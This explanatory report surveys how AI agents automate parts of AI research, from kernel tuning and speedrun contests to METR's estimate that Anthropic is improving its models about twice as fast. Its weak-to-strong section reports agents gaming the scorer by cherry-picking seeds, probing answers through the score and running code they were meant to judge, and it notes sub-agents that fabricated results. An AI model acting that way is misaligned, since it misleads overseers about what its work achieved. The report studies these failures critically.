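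The second number is so much smaller because the kernel does only part of the work. If it takes up a share f of the training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19 f.

A saving of 1 percent implies that f was about 5 percent, so even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5 percent.

Saving 1 percent of a frontier training run is worth a lot of money, but it improves the model only indirectly. A faster kernel does the same multiplications in less time, so the model improves only if the company spends the saved time on more training or experiments. AlphaEvolve benefits only after people train a new Gemini and connect it to the system, and 1 percent more training would hardly make that model better at designing kernels.

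People also do a good deal of work outside the automated loop. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers built an environment and ran a small search. They then worked out why results on held-out data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimizing, fixed the problem and started a larger search.

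### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, described a much simpler system called autoresearch. Kahn (2026) explains how it works in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, an article for Fortune. An agent edits the 630 lines of code that train a small language model. Each experiment has a fixed time limit and produces one number. The agent uses the results so far to choose another change and tries it.

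In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. Fewer than 3 percent of the experiments were useful, but this matters little when each one takes little compute and needs no attention from a person. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11 percent faster. This is modest evidence that the gains were real, because the agent had not used that model to choose the changes. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the same approach on a model for company data and reported a 19 percent gain after 37 experiments overnight.

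Kahn points out that this wasn't quite self-improvement. The agent ran on a large commercial model and tuned the training of a different, far smaller one, so more rounds would not have made the agent better at research. Karpathy expected the frontier laboratories to go further, with swarms of agents tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones.

Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that also search automatically for better model designs and training settings. The loop is indeed old, but the system comes up with changes in a different way. AutoML mostly relies on random variation or evolutionary search within limits that people set, whereas a language model can write arbitrary code, read research papers and learn from the last experiment.

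### The NanoGPT speedrun

The company Prime Intellect ran the same kind of loop, with its own instructions, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which participants train a model with 124 million weights until its prediction error falls to a set level. In the track the company chose, the goal is to use as few training steps as possible. Participants may change only the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments) and related settings, such as the starting weights and how fast the model learns at each stage.

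Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in the spring when Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours on high-end GPUs. Both beat the human record of 2,990 training steps, Claude with 2,930 and Codex with 2,950. Prime Intellect doesn't say how many individual changes were kept, but removing unnecessary parts from Claude's last recipe and retuning the rest saved about 20 steps. The agents seldom simplified recipes unprompted and tended to add to them instead.

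The winning recipes combined methods that people had already published. One important component, an optimizer variant called Contra-Muon, came from another participant's public submission. Claude found it only because a restart made it look at the submissions again. In a separate round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and none that passed improved on the baseline.

The agents weren't fully independent. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing, but also to enforce the rules or to move an agent off a method it was stuck on. Claude kept stopping to ask for instructions, and lost about 22 hours that way in its first run. Codex never stopped, but it could spend hours varying the same few settings.

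In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* repeated the test with 18 newer and older models and no internet access. Each agent started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. By then the best claimed human result had dropped to 2,600. The table gives a selection from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the full list of results:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run | Share of the gap closed |
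|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |

GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in the spring, when it could read other people's submissions and Claude's notes. In a later run, without them and with much less time, it barely improved on the starting recipe. Even allowing for the shorter time, the difference suggests that its spring result depended heavily on borrowed ideas.

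Fable 5 did far better without any such help. Almost all the models tried similar ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, which was sometimes caused by a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the results don't show whether Opus 5 or Kimi K3 is better, but Fable 5's lead is too large to be luck.

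Even so, no model found a fundamentally new method. The gains also slowed. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the following week or so.

To compare agents with people on cost, METR (2026), which measures what AI agents can do, proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which human researchers give better value than agents. It estimated that each further 1 percent improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labor. An agent that achieves the same gain for less than this in computing and model fees is cheaper than human researchers. The comparison can change as a contest matures and improvements get harder to find.

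### From 3 times to 52 times faster

Anthropic gives every new model the same small research task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. According to Data Science Dojo, a later model, Mythos 5, reached 69.6 times on what appears to be the same test.

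This is good evidence that newer models are much better at this kind of engineering, and the results are comparable because the starting point stays the same. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. The test code evidently had a lot of room for improvement, but frontier training code has much less because engineers have spent years on it. The Gemini kernel is a better guide to how much improvement is still possible there. Prime Intellect also notes that Anthropic's internal test of this kind uses ordinary processors, whereas frontier training runs on large numbers of specialized chips.

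The speedups don't build on one another either, since each model starts from the original code. The models producing the speedups improved between May 2025 and April 2026 because Anthropic trained new ones, and the test can't measure how much earlier models contributed to that training.

### Nine agents and one open question

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents had to devise the research ideas as well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than they are.

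The weak teacher was a model with 0.5 billion weights, and the strong student had 4 billion. On the main dataset, the student had to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer, and it learned from the teacher's partly wrong labels. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score),

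where the best possible score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 percent right and the best possible score is 80, a student that gets 75 has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The researchers started nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked in parallel as equals, not as sub-agents of an orchestrator. Each had its own workspace and chose its own hypotheses and experiments. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a shared store. In trial runs, copying every finding into each agent's workspace worked best. When the agents had to search a database, they tried a few keywords and missed results they didn't know to look for.

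Each agent also got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using the model's internal activity or changing the weight of the training examples. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap. Telling them to follow a fixed sequence of steps also worsened results, because they launched full training runs before testing whether an idea made sense.

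| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, 800 agent-hours in total |
| Approach | Tuned four published methods | Proposed and tested their own |
| Share of the gap recovered | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Cost | – | About $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour |

The difference is very large, but the researchers had a different job from the agents: tuning known methods as a baseline. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' hours.

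The agents could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct answer. On a programming dataset, agents bypassed both the teacher and the student by running the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tactics. They disqualified the cheating entries, but the agents had still used the test data to guide their search, so the 0.97 probably includes some luck.

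Tests on other data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which is still about twice the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects those labels using the strong model's preferences. Performance improved by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect they drew out the large model's preferences too crudely. They also warn that agents tend to find tricks that depend on one particular dataset and model. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents'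 most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models, well below the best method's 0.97. Nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method on a model as large as Sonnet 4.

### A second attempt on a Claude model

A follow-up in August dealt with some of these weaknesses. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that make small models less prone to ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. This time the agents never saw the test questions. A method had to improve several benchmarks at once without harming general abilities, and the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden until the end.

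The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behavior. All ten also helped on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score.

The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to work out an idea. The agents found something better than the researchers' ideas on all seven problems the researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had only one try, without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 tries. The agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

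In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. Over 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72 percent in the released Opus 4.8. The 65 percent figure is probably a little too high, because the same automated audit was used to guide the search and measure the result.

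Here an AI did part of the kind of work needed to train a more capable successor, on a production model and with a useful result. However, the retraining changed the model's behavior rather than its capabilities, and nobody tested whether the retrained model would be better at that work.

### Research questions without a score

In all the experiments so far, the agents could use a program to measure how well they were doing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without such a program. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders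 had spent months on the same question.

One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model fees, a GPU budget and full internet access, and could ask several AI reviewers for comments on its drafts.

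| | Personas | Detecting changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired their GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Most of the study's co-authors had expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors. The agents also reported their results honestly. Although sub-agents made up or misreported results five times, the main agent caught every case.

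The agents' first ideas were also good, and the graders said they resembled their own early ideas. The agents did worse once these ideas ran into difficulties. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that what it had been asked to build was impossible. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts don't show that nothing can work.

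The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed the fatal objections among dozens of minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and never started over. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had been the problem. This agent did better at finding and using real data. But it spent most of its $3,000 trying out ideas, had little left to test the most promising one properly, and ran out of money in just over two days. It made no new contribution either. The researchers had earlier asked the stronger Claude Fable 5 to fix the OpenClaw scaffold after some failed pilot runs. Fable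 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none solved the main problems.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. But the problems the graders describe are basic, and a more generous reader would probably still have rejected both papers.

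### Do newer models change the picture?

The results above show how fast agents improve at tasks that are scored. In the NanoGPT speedrun, GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent of the gap and Fable 5 closed 82 percent. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the strongest models. On *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery from November, GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 problems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other model tested solved more than 24. The agents aren't told what form the answer will take, so they have to do more than tune, but the problems aren't about machine learning and each has a solution to find.

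The evidence on open-ended work is thinner. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and carried each one through to a finished paper. AI reviewers rated the five papers at or near the standard for a workshop but below that for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. The study concludes that the agents are weakest at finding questions that matter.

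Other automated reviews have been more favorable. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI reviewer gave papers by Claude Code an average score of 5.45, about the same as human submissions to another leading conference (5.42), and 21 percent of the Claude Code papers scored above the acceptance threshold. The reviewer seems to be the same Stanford tool that recommended accepting early drafts in the shadow evaluation, though experts rejected the final versions. AI reviewers can also miss problems more serious than dullness. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which about 80 percent of the coding agents' tasks contained invented or invalid results.

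Anthropic has tried to measure judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It then showed a model the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whose choice was better. It judged Opus 4.5's choice better 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time in April 2026. As Anthropic says, the comparison favors the models, because the researcher could have done better in every example. The increase between the two models is therefore more meaningful than either percentage.

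Agents with fixed weights can improve with experience only through their notes. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) tested whether agents learn from one research task to the next. For Claude Code, it reports that about two-thirds of cases showed "negative transfer", which normally means that earlier experience made the result worse.

### Which parts of research agents can do

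Given a clear question, agents can now do most of the work needed to get a measured result. They write the code, run the experiments, fix what breaks and tune the method, often faster and more cheaply than people. This also holds outside toy problems. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents all improved on published machine-learning methods for scientific data. The best agent's average improvement was 10.4 percent, although three of the 20 benchmarks account for more than half of that gain.

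Agents can also suggest reasonable hypotheses, at least at the start of a project. They don't reliably choose a question worth asking, decide how much evidence is enough, or give up on a failing approach and find a better one. In the successful projects, people had done much of this in advance by picking the problem and designing the scoring method.

Wen and colleagues doubt that research taste matters as much as it seems. If agents can test hundreds of ideas cheaply, they may come across the one that a researcher with good taste would have picked. This worked in their experiment, but only because the score separated good ideas from bad ones. In the shadow evaluation, the agents could have made many more attempts but didn't, and they had no reliable way to recognize a good one.

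How much these agents can speed up AI development depends heavily on how much progress comes from problems whose solutions can be scored. Anthropic argues that most of it does, because breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart, and in between researchers scale systems up, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at the frontier is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, agents with poor judgment could still speed up AI development a great deal, as long as people keep choosing the problems and building tests that are hard to cheat.

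## AI's part in building frontier models

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use their current models to help build the next ones, which then take over that job. Most of the agents in the previous section worked on small models that could never take over the agents' own job. People also work at every stage of development at these companies, so the published figures describe what people and AI achieve together.

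### From idea to release

Building a frontier model takes a large staff many months. The stages overlap, and a disappointing experiment can send researchers back to an earlier one, but the work runs roughly as follows:

1. Ideas. Researchers decide what the next model should do better and which methods to try. Models can propose methods too. According to Anthropic, people still have the advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.
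2. Code. An engineer sets a goal, and an agent works out a method and writes most of the program. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer then checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Engineers direct the work and review it as well.
3. Experiments. Researchers test changes on small models before they risk an expensive training run. Agents can carry out a well-specified experiment on their own, but people generally decide which experiments are worth running.
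4. Data. The company collects and filters text for the first stage of training and prepares tasks and examples for later stages. AI can write some of this material, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it prepared safety examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers had set the goal of that experiment.
5. The training run. People decide how large the model will be and commit a great many chips to it for weeks or months. AI helps to make the run cheaper, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini, and to keep it going. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, which took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.
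6. Evaluation. Before release, the company tests what the model can do and what harm it might cause. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outside groups. AI can run and grade many such tests. People decide which risks to look for and what result would be unacceptable.
7. Release. The company's leaders decide whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards. Anthropic's employees get access earlier, so a model can start helping with its successor before the public has heard of it.

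AI does most of its work in the middle of this list, where it writes code, runs experiments and fixes failed jobs. People can check the results of these tasks fairly quickly. People still choose the research directions, and it is much harder to check whether a direction was worth a year of work.

### Anthropic's figures on its own staff

In June 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed productivity figures. As of May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

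Most of that increase was recent. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic gives the baseline period as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Kwa uses 2021–2024, which fits Anthropic's statement that output per engineer stayed constant over those years.

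These two figures are consistent with engineers still writing code. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. The engineer still writes 160 lines a day if Claude writes 80 percent of the code, more than before, and 80 lines if Claude writes 90 percent. Some people at Anthropic have stopped writing code entirely, including one who had written none for about five months.

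Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The company doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to what it would have been without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

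The wording about projects people would have done anyway matters because AI also makes new kinds of work worthwhile. In April, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to it for that long, so counting it as four years of saved labor would exaggerate the gain.

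Self-reports have a poor record in this field. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the level of detail and framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers. In a study from early 2025, which Kwa describes, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, which explains part of the error.

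Anthropic measures the share of coding sessions in which Claude succeeds without needing corrections, which doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own speed. On the most open-ended tasks, this share rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. However, another Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and it may miss some of the same errors as the first. The rate can also change with the mix of tasks.

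### How much research eight times the code buys

Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies about research. The calculation uses a standard formula from economics for products that need two inputs, here code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, reading and discussing results. If code output grows by a factor M, and researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, their total output grows by

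U = M^β.

If they spent half their time coding, β is 0.5 and U is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes AI helps only with coding. If it also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, U would be about 3.2.

The formula assumes that researchers can replace other work with code to a moderate degree. Kwa also tried other assumptions:

| Can code replace other research work? | Coding speed per hour | Time spent coding | Research output |
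|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

Code output grows eightfold in all three rows. In the top row, AI writes code extremely fast, but researchers soon have all the code they need and spend most of their day on other things. In the bottom row, AI speeds up coding much less, but researchers spend almost all their time on it. Research output is nearly the same in all three rows. Kwa calls this a mathematical coincidence, since it happens only when code output has grown by a factor close to e² (about 7.4).

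The calculation counts a line of code today as equal to one from before 2025, which is doubtful. In METR's early-2025 study, ten developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives a real increase of about 4.4 times. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, research output grows by only about 1.8 to 2.1 times.

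People also use agents to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, examples include a tool that draws a diagram of every task in a project, and a complete reworking of one project's statistics for a single check. This code has some value, but much less per line. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

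Even that wouldn't make Anthropic's models improve 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, in which research speed grows with researchers' productivity to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, productivity of 2.83 times gives

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77.

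This may reconcile Anthropic's productivity figures with its April statement that AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress. On these assumptions, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double that pace.

### METR's assessment

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes how Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. They accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly to analyze data.

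METR saw more than outsiders normally do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores of internal models and a forecast for a future model. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself. METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests and remove confidential information from the published text.

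In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025:

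| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One of these assumptions is how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. A rise from 50 to 60 percent on a benchmark and a rise from 85 to 95 are both ten points, but the last questions may be much harder than the middle ones. The index has to assume how much harder they are, and that affects how fast recent progress seems. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

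METR offers two explanations for why the estimate dropped to 1.4 after METR included other developers' models. The index may have rated Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 may be too low. METR's overall judgment allows for both, since METR would not have been surprised by either 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

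Including Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting increase in the pace of progress more plausible than a single jump. METR placed these models on the same timeline as the released ones, dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and ordinary progress otherwise. However, the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make any later change look larger.

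### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the largest cause. By October 2026, METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, which Bot Mutiny summarizes as "perhaps about 80 percent".

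METR acknowledges that the 80 percent figure is a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. As a rough illustration, if the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other changes for about 0.2. If the pace has only gone to 1.4, AI would account for about 0.3 of the extra 0.4.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more of them. This fits the experiments in the previous section, where agents made up for weak judgment by testing many ideas. Quick experiments can still produce nothing useful, though, and each one uses computing power.

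Readers can't check the judgment about AI's share, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving, details of possible bottlenecks and several intermediate measurements. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

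METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Anthropic canceled a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety work before METR reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is wrong, but much of the case for it depends on METR's reputation.

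### The dispute over a factor of two

The difference between slightly less than two and slightly more matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that AI caused the increase.

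According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but not yet a doubling. The private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below 2x but calling a value above 2x plausible. Anthropic thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

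In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from data published later that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

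The disagreement is smaller than it might appear, because every central estimate was close to two. The measurement is also far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the data can't give the yes-or-no answer that a threshold at two requires.

### Why the multipliers disagree

Anthropic's speedup figures range from 2x to 12x, depending on the measure. The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence.

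| Increase | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times, spring 2026 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 |
| 4 times, March 2026 | Researchers' estimates of their own output | Working without AI |
| About 12 times, October 2026 | Staff estimates of their own speed | Working without the model |
| 1.9 times, year to October 2026 | Yearly rise in a benchmark index | March 2024 to October 2025 |

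All four could be accurate at once. Suppose an experiment takes one day to program and three days to run. If AI cuts the programming to an hour, the researcher works several times as fast, but the result still takes just over three days to arrive, instead of four. The researcher can use the free time to prepare other experiments, if there are enough chips to run them.

Cotra works in the opposite direction and asks how much faster researchers must work for a company's models to improve twice as fast:

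1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If each used to contribute half, the methods must improve three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power grows no faster than before, researchers' work must increase by the square of the desired speed-up. A speed-up of two to three times therefore requires four to nine times as much work.
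3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months, keeping up the faster pace takes even more work, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Ten is close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff reported, which Cotra finds surprising. The agreement doesn't strongly support either number. Cotra accepts that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and the result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the pace of progress is 1.4 times what it was, instead of double, the first step requires methods to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the second requires only about three times as much work.

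That lower result is near Kwa's July estimate of 2.5. Kwa's calculation was also for an earlier date and counted only help with code, so part of the gap between Kwa's and Cotra's estimates may be real progress in the months between, though public data don't show how much.

### What a steeper benchmark curve can mean

Benchmark trends measure the models themselves, so they avoid the problems of counting lines of code or surveying staff. But they mainly cover tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that nobody knows how well METR's finding applies to more complicated real-world work. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum.

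AI progress can also speed up without AI doing any of the research, because a single good idea can have that effect whether a person or an AI came up with it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026. The cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

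Combining data from several companies can also produce an apparent acceleration. Todd gives a revenue example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the growth rate for frontier companies rose from 3.2 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026, and neither company needed to speed up for this to happen. Similarly, a trend that tracks the best model from any company can bend upward when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

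Another common measure is the length of the software tasks a model can reliably complete, based on how long they take people. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. Its three examples are Claude Opus 3, which could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6, which could complete twelve-hour tasks a year after that. The length rose about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, but three models are too few to show whether growth is slowing or speeding up. The reported doubling time is based on many more models.

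METR's case is stronger than one based only on a steeper curve, because METR could also use internal data, interviews and training compute figures to compare possible causes. Outsiders mostly can't see this evidence.

### Google's two accounts of Gemini 4

In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, Google found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work. It also found that some components of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved.

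Speeding up one part of a project a great deal may have little effect on the whole, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel. Suppose a model takes 100 days to develop, and 20 of them go into writing code. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, it takes 4 days and the whole project takes 84, which is only about 1.2 times as fast. If people then have to spend ten more days reviewing the code, the project takes 94 days, which is less than 1.1 times as fast.

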